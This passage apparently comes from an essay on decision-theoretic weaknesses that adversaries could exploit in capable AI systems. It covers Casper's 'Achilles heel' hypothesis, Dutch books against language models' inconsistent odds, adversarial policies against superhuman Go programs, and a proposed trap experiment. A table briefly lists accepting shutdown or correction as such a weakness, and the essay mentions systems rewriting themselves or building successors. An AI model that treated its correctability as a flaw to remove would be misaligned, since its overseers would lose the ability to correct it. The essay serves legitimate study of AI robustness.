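Bales's doubts about the pressure itself matter more here. Companies face fierce competition, yet many boards decide by majority vote, which can produce circular preferences. Suppose Alice and Bob prefer plan X to Y, Bob and Carol prefer Y to Z, and Carol and Alice prefer Z to X. Starting with X, the board would pay to swap to Z, then to Y, then back to X. Bales infers that either this vulnerability costs companies little in practice or majority voting has advantages that make up for it.

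AI systems might also gain little from becoming immune to such exploitation. To profit from circular preferences, someone has to know about them, want to exploit them and have the right things to trade. That person could often take advantage of the system more simply, by lying to it or by knowing more about the stock market. Developers could also put the effort of making preferences consistent into improving the system's understanding of finance instead, and perfect consistency may require more computation than any system can manage. Bales therefore expects competitive pressure to make systems less exploitable mainly in situations they often meet, or where exploitation is a serious risk. He allows that the balance might shift if adversaries obtain a system's source code.

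The four conditions also wouldn't reveal some of the flaws that predictors exploit. A CDT agent who pays $1 for a box worth 75 cents can have perfectly consistent preferences and maximise expected utility as CDT calculates it. Bales sets aside the dispute between CDT and EDT. Pressure to stop losing money might still correct the agent, but only if it met such sellers often enough.

### Casper's hypothesis and survey

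Casper calls a weakness an "Achilles heel" if it has four properties:

- Designers or training can introduce it.
- It stays in the system over time.
- It causes failures in rare situations.
- It does little or no harm in ordinary ones.

Casper hypothesizes that even a superintelligent agent can have such weaknesses. In his view, evidence that people could rarely or never build systems with them at or above the human level would refute this. The hypothesis only concerns what is possible, so it is compatible with Bales's conclusion. Bales expects flaws to survive where exploitation is rare, and the weaknesses Casper describes cause trouble in those situations. Casper's hypothesis does contradict the view that capable systems will have no such flaws.

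Casper surveys nine candidates:

| Weakness | How a system might acquire it | What it does in the wrong situation |
|---|---|---|
| Accepting correction | Designers make it indifferent to being switched off or changed | Gives up its current goals |
| EDT | It learns only from what actually happened | Pays in XOR Blackmail |
| CDT | It also learns from what other actions would have earned | Buys boxes from a predictor |
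| Judging acts by future rewards alone | Most standard reinforcement learning | Takes both boxes when it can see the million |
| Belief that it is in a simulation | Teaching | Tries to please imaginary simulators |
| Assumptions about its own existence | Example problems | Accepts bets that lose for certain |
| Estimates of future reward that grow without limit | Value estimates that build on one another | Puts off collecting a reward forever |
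| Refusal to guess initial probabilities | Training on one school of statistics | Pays to swap envelopes again and again |
| Trust in proofs about its own actions | Teaching | Falls for spurious proofs or refuses to cross Troll Bridge |

The envelope case shows how plausible the faulty reasoning can be. Two envelopes each contain at least $8, and one contains twice as much as the other. The agent holds an envelope containing X dollars and reasons that the other is equally likely to contain 2X or X/2, which averages 1.25X. That is at least $2 more than X, so the agent pays $1 to swap. The same reasoning then favours swapping back.

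Casper's account of how a system might acquire CDT has some experimental support. A learner in Newcomb's problem that sees only its own winnings finds that taking one box pays better. If it also sees what the other choice would have paid with the boxes filled as they were, taking both looks better every time. *Kimi likes causal decision theory more after RL* describes an experiment that used reinforcement learning to train the language model Kimi K2.6 on Prisoner's Dilemmas against a twin. Afterwards, the model was 3.4 times as likely to call CDT the correct theory, over 1,000 samples. Training on a narrow game therefore changed its answers to an abstract question, but this doesn't show that the model would lose more money to a predictor.

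### A bet that loses $2 whichever way the coin lands

The survey also contains a Dutch book that needs no predictor. Researchers put a woman called Sleeping Beauty to sleep on Sunday and toss a fair coin. If it lands heads, they wake her only on Monday. If it lands tails, they wake her on Monday, give her a drug that makes her forget waking, and wake her again on Tuesday. When she wakes, she can't tell which day it is or how the coin landed.

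Philosophers disagree about what probability she should then assign to heads. "Halfers" say 1/2, because the coin is fair and she always knew she would wake up at least once. "Thirders" say 1/3, because only one of the three possible awakenings follows heads.

On Sunday, a bookmaker offers her one bet. He offers her another each time she wakes.

| | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| Sunday's bet | −$13 | +$16 |
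| Bet on waking on Monday | +$11 | −$9 |
| Bet on waking on Tuesday | She isn't awake | −$9 |
| Total | −$2 | −$2 |

Sunday's bet is worth 0.5 × $16 − 0.5 × $13 = $1.50, so she accepts. If she is a halfer who follows CDT, she values the bet offered when she wakes at 0.5 × $11 − 0.5 × $9 = $1 and accepts that too. She treats any other awakening as beyond her influence, so she counts the $9 loss only once. She ends up $2 poorer in either case, although she could have declined every bet.

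She loses this way only if she is a halfer and follows CDT. A thirder who follows CDT values the bet on waking at about −$2.33 and declines. A halfer who follows EDT also declines. She knows that if she accepts on one day she will accept on the other, so she expects to lose $18 on tails and values the bet at −$3.50.

EDT agents lose $2 in a different version, whether they are halfers or thirders. Beauty now wakes on both days. Monday's room is black or white, and a coin determines whether Tuesday's room is grey or the opposite of Monday's colour. Beforehand, she accepts a bet that wins $22 if Tuesday's room is grey and loses $20 otherwise. Whenever she wakes in a black or white room, the bookmaker offers a bet that loses $24 if Tuesday's room is grey and wins $9 otherwise. At that point she thinks grey has a 1/3 chance. Under EDT, she counts the $9 twice, because she will accept in both rooms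 if neither is grey:

Value on waking: 2/3 × $18 − 1/3 × $24 = $4

She accepts and loses $2 whether Tuesday's room is grey ($22 − $24) or not (−$20 + $18). A CDT agent counts the $9 once, values the bet at −$2 and declines.

These stories are unrealistic for people, but an operator can easily restart a program without its memories or ask the same model questions in separate chats.

### Would such a flaw last?

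Casper concedes that many of his candidate weaknesses may not last. A system that has read about decision theory may recognise its own mistake, and he sees this risk especially for taught beliefs, such as the halfer position. A system could also rewrite itself. For example, an EDT agent that expects to face the smoking lesion problem would switch to CDT beforehand if it could. A system could also build a successor using a different training method, which might not reproduce the flaw. Casper accepts that most of these weaknesses don't survive by default once a system builds successors.

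A commenter under *Pitfalls for AI Systems via Decision Theoretic Adversaries*, Casper's short account of the hypothesis, goes further, arguing that an AI system that such puzzles can stop will probably run into them on its own. On this view, the systems to worry about are the ones that the puzzles don't stop. This is a good point about puzzles that arise naturally, like endless postponement, but it doesn't apply to those that an adversary has to set up.

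A system can also keep a flaw after learning about it. The CDT buyer in the Adversarial Offer can foresee that he will regret buying a box and still buys one. A CDT system may also see no reason to rewrite itself, as in Retro Blackmail, where the adversary already has a copy of its old code.

Bales adds a reason why a system might deliberately pass a flaw on to its successor. Suppose the system prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. A consistent successor has to drop one of these preferences, and might end up preferring A to C. It would then pay to swap C for A, which by the original system's preferences means losing money and getting a worse outcome.

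More of the same training may not help. *Understanding as No-Arbitrage* (2026) proves that a language model can reach the exact optimum of its training objective and still give inconsistent odds. For example, suppose texts in one language affirm a claim 60% of the time and texts in another affirm it 40% of the time. A model that predicts text perfectly will reproduce both figures. If it trades at those odds, a bookmaker can pay 40 cents in one language for a share worth $1 if the claim is true, then sell it back for 60 cents in the other, making 20 cents whether or not the claim is true.

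### Superhuman Go programs that lose to weak opponents

The best evidence that a narrow flaw can survive repeated repairs comes from real games lost by programs that play the board game Go. The attack in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) gets a much stronger program to form a ring of stones around a small enemy group. The program misjudges how vulnerable the ring is, and the attacker captures the ring. One of the researchers learned to beat several superhuman programs this way without a computer's help.

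Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, report that the original attacker won 97% of its games against a 2022 version of KataGo, the strongest open-source Go program. They then tested three defences:

- KataGo's developer added positions from the attack to its training. The improved program never lost to the original attacker. But after more training, which took only 8% as much computing power as the defence, the attacker won 92% of its games.
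- The researchers alternately trained a defender and an attacker for nine rounds. A newly trained attacker still beat the final defender in 81% of games, after using less than 5% of the defender's computing power. It did worse when the defender searched longer before each move.
- They built a Go program of professional strength on a different type of neural network. It lost to the same kind of attack.

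Human novices can learn to defend against the attack from a simple explanation, but the programs kept losing to slight variations of it. One attacker exploited a separate weakness, winning 91% of its games against a late 2023 version of KataGo by getting it to give away two stones for no reason.

These results show that superhuman ability doesn't by itself remove a weakness that an adversary can find with few resources. The flaw causes failures in rare positions, does little harm elsewhere and persists after attempts to fix it, much as Casper's definition requires. But the programs misjudge shapes on a board, which is different from following a bad decision rule. They also couldn't study their defeats and redesign themselves, so we can't infer from these results whether a system that could do so would keep such a flaw.

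### What language models answer

In 2023, Casper tried his dilemmas on OpenAI's GPT-4 and reported the results in *GPT-4 is easily controlled/exploited with tricky decision theoretic dilemmas*. GPT-4 paid in XOR Blackmail, took the halfer position and accepted the argument for swapping envelopes, wrongly stating in the process that 24 divided by 100 is 6. It did better on Newcomb's problem, where Casper needed a handful of tries to get a wrong answer. In the version with transparent boxes, it answered correctly twice before getting it wrong. He couldn't trick it with Löb's theorem, because it reasoned about the theorem too poorly to follow the argument.

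Testing a model until it fails shows that it can fail, but not how often it does. One commenter asked whether GPT-4 had fallen for the dilemmas or just produced likely text, and Casper agreed that it was probably best to think of GPT-4 as a text predictor. Another commenter objected that the difference disappears once someone connects the model to a robot that carries out what it writes.

Newer models do much better on such questions. In December 2024, Oesterheld and co-authors published a set of questions on Newcomb-like problems. They found that models with better scores on these questions and on general tests were more likely to take one box, according to *Every major LLM is a 1-box smoking thirder*. A larger set, DTBench, has 407 questions with correct answers, most written by Oesterheld. Random guessing scores 40%, according to the research group Epoch AI. Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues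 (2026) report in *Introducing the Conceptual Reasoning Index* that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 answered 98% of the DTBench questions correctly. They also tested whether models' beliefs and preferences on conceptual questions were consistent, for instance whether a model ever gave "A and B" a higher probability than A alone. Even the best models scored well below perfect on that test.

*Every major LLM is a 1-box smoking thirder* describes an informal test from early 2026. All seven models (Gemini 3, Grok 4, Claude Opus 4.5, Kimi K2.5, ChatGPT 5.2, Qwen3-Max and DeepSeek V3.2) chose one box in Newcomb's problem and the thirder position in Sleeping Beauty. If they bet accordingly, the first set of Sleeping Beauty bets wouldn't work on them. The second set might, if they also reason like EDT agents when they wake.

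In the next version of the test, the opaque box held $1,001 instead of $1,000,000. With a predictor who is right 99% of the time, EDT now favours taking both boxes, which is worth about $1,010, compared with $991 for taking only the opaque box. DeepSeek and Kimi switched to taking both. Grok calculated nearly the same figures as DeepSeek but still took one box, which would be right with a perfect predictor but doesn't fit Grok's own calculation.

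The Kimi experimenters also asked Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol which decision theory they preferred, and both chose FDT in all 100 samples. An agent that followed FDT would refuse the boxes in the Adversarial Offer and wouldn't pay in XOR Blackmail. But a model may describe FDT accurately and still not follow it when it has money to spend.

### Odds that a bookmaker could exploit

In *Dutch Books for Language Models*, Andrews and Sarkar (2026) tested whether a bookmaker could make a guaranteed profit from models' forecasts. They showed 15 models the last 60 daily returns of a stock and asked for the probabilities of 14 related events on the next trading day, each in a separate session. In one case, a model gave 40% to a small fall, 38.33% to a small rise and 81.67% to a small move in either direction. A bookmaker could buy a $1 share in each of the two separate events for a total of 78.33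 cents and sell a $1 share in the combined event for 81.67 cents. The payouts cancel, so the bookmaker gains 3.3 cents whatever happens, or about 1.1 cents for each dollar of shares traded.

The largest guaranteed profit ranged from an average of 0.2 cents per dollar against OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B to 19.9 cents against Mistral Small 3.2. Claude Fable 5, Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol were all more exploitable than GPT-OSS-120B, an older open-weight model. More accurate forecasters tended to be more consistent, but newer models weren't always better.

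Irrelevant remarks could make GPT-OSS-120B's answers less consistent. Consistency fell when the person asking mentioned having had coffee that morning, and fell much more when they mentioned a gut feeling that the probability was around 70%. The model gave the same answer in all five attempts 95% of the time, so random variation wasn't the main cause of the inconsistency. When the model saw all 14 questions together, almost all of the inconsistency disappeared.

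*From Prompts to Posteriors* (Filbry, Melo and Gal, 2026) found a similar pattern with 30 groups of related questions about future events. When the questions in a group were asked in separate chats, a bookmaker could exploit more than half of the groups for almost every combination of model and type of inconsistency. Within a single chat, the share fell to 10% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and to one group in 30 for Gemma 4 31B. These models can apply the rules of probability when they see their other answers, but like Sleeping Beauty, they are most vulnerable when they must choose without remembering what else they have agreed to.

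Nobody traded at these odds, so no model lost anything. If Bales is right, the inconsistencies may remain because there is little pressure to remove a weakness that nobody exploits.

### Games against an opponent

Games bring the models closer to a real interaction. Foster (2026), in *Do Language Models Mix?*, had six models play a one-round game against "another participant". In one version, these were the payoffs, with the model's own listed first:

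| | Opponent plays Left | Opponent plays Right |
|---|---|---|
| Model plays Top | $80, $10 | $10, $20 |
| Model plays Bottom | $10, $20 | $20, $10 |

In equilibrium, where neither player can gain by changing strategy alone, the model plays Top half the time. But the $80 prize makes Top tempting, and when allowed to reason first, all six models chose it in at least 95% of trials with prizes in these proportions. In an earlier experiment, 96% of people also chose Top. An opponent who expects Top will play Right, so the model gets $10. If it had played Top half the time, it would have averaged at least $15 whatever the opponent did.

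The models were also predictable when they had no reason to favour either action. In a version with symmetrical prizes, Claude Haiku 5.5, GPT-6 Luna and Gemini 3.8 Flash each chose whichever action came first in the list in at least 348 of 360 trials. A random-number tool helped them follow probabilities that Foster prescribed, but most models remained exploitable in the game itself. The money was imaginary, and these three aren't their makers' strongest models. Still, the results suggest that a language model's randomness won't reliably protect it from a seller like the one in the Adversarial Offer.

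In *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?*, Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues (2026) told nine models how similar they were to their opponent in a Prisoner's Dilemma. Six, including DeepSeek V4 Pro and Grok 4.20, always defected at 0% similarity and always cooperated at 100%. GPT 5.4 mini defected every time, even at 100%, as a CDT agent would, so two copies of it playing each other would both do worse than two cooperators. Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated in 70% of trials at 80% similarity but went back to always defecting at higher levels.

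Models that cooperate with similar players can also be exploited. Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5 responded to similarity scores even when the scores were random noise, so an opponent might be able to invent a high score and then defect. Kundu and colleagues also cite Anthropic's evaluations of Claude Opus 4.7, in which more capable models had attitudes more favourable to EDT. If models act on those attitudes, more capable ones may be less vulnerable to the Adversarial Offer but more vulnerable to XOR Blackmail.

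### An experiment that would separate the two claims

Nobody appears to have tested whether capable models stop losing to such adversaries when the losses matter to them. Researchers could give several generations of models a budget they need for later tasks. Most tasks would be ordinary, but a few would contain a trap: boxes from a seller who has already run copies of the model, Sleeping Beauty bets with a restart between awakenings, or a bookmaker who trades on the odds the model gives in separate chats. The model could always decline.

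An experiment could let some models keep notes on their losses, change their own instructions and help train a successor, while a control group could do none of these. Whenever a trap stopped working on a model, the researchers would train a new adversary against that model, as Tseng and colleagues did in Go, and record how much computing power the training took.

If capable systems correct themselves, losses should approach zero in newer generations, and new exploits should eventually cost more to find than they earn. If some of Casper's weaknesses last, the models should keep improving at ordinary tasks while cheap new adversaries continue to take their money. Bales's view is a reason to vary how often the traps appear. Models might learn to avoid a trap that appears in one of every ten tasks, but never learn to avoid one that appears in one of every ten thousand.

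The researchers should also give each model the same dilemmas as written questions beforehand. If a model correctly explains why nobody should buy a box and then buys one, that would show that high scores on written puzzles don't protect an agent from exploitation.
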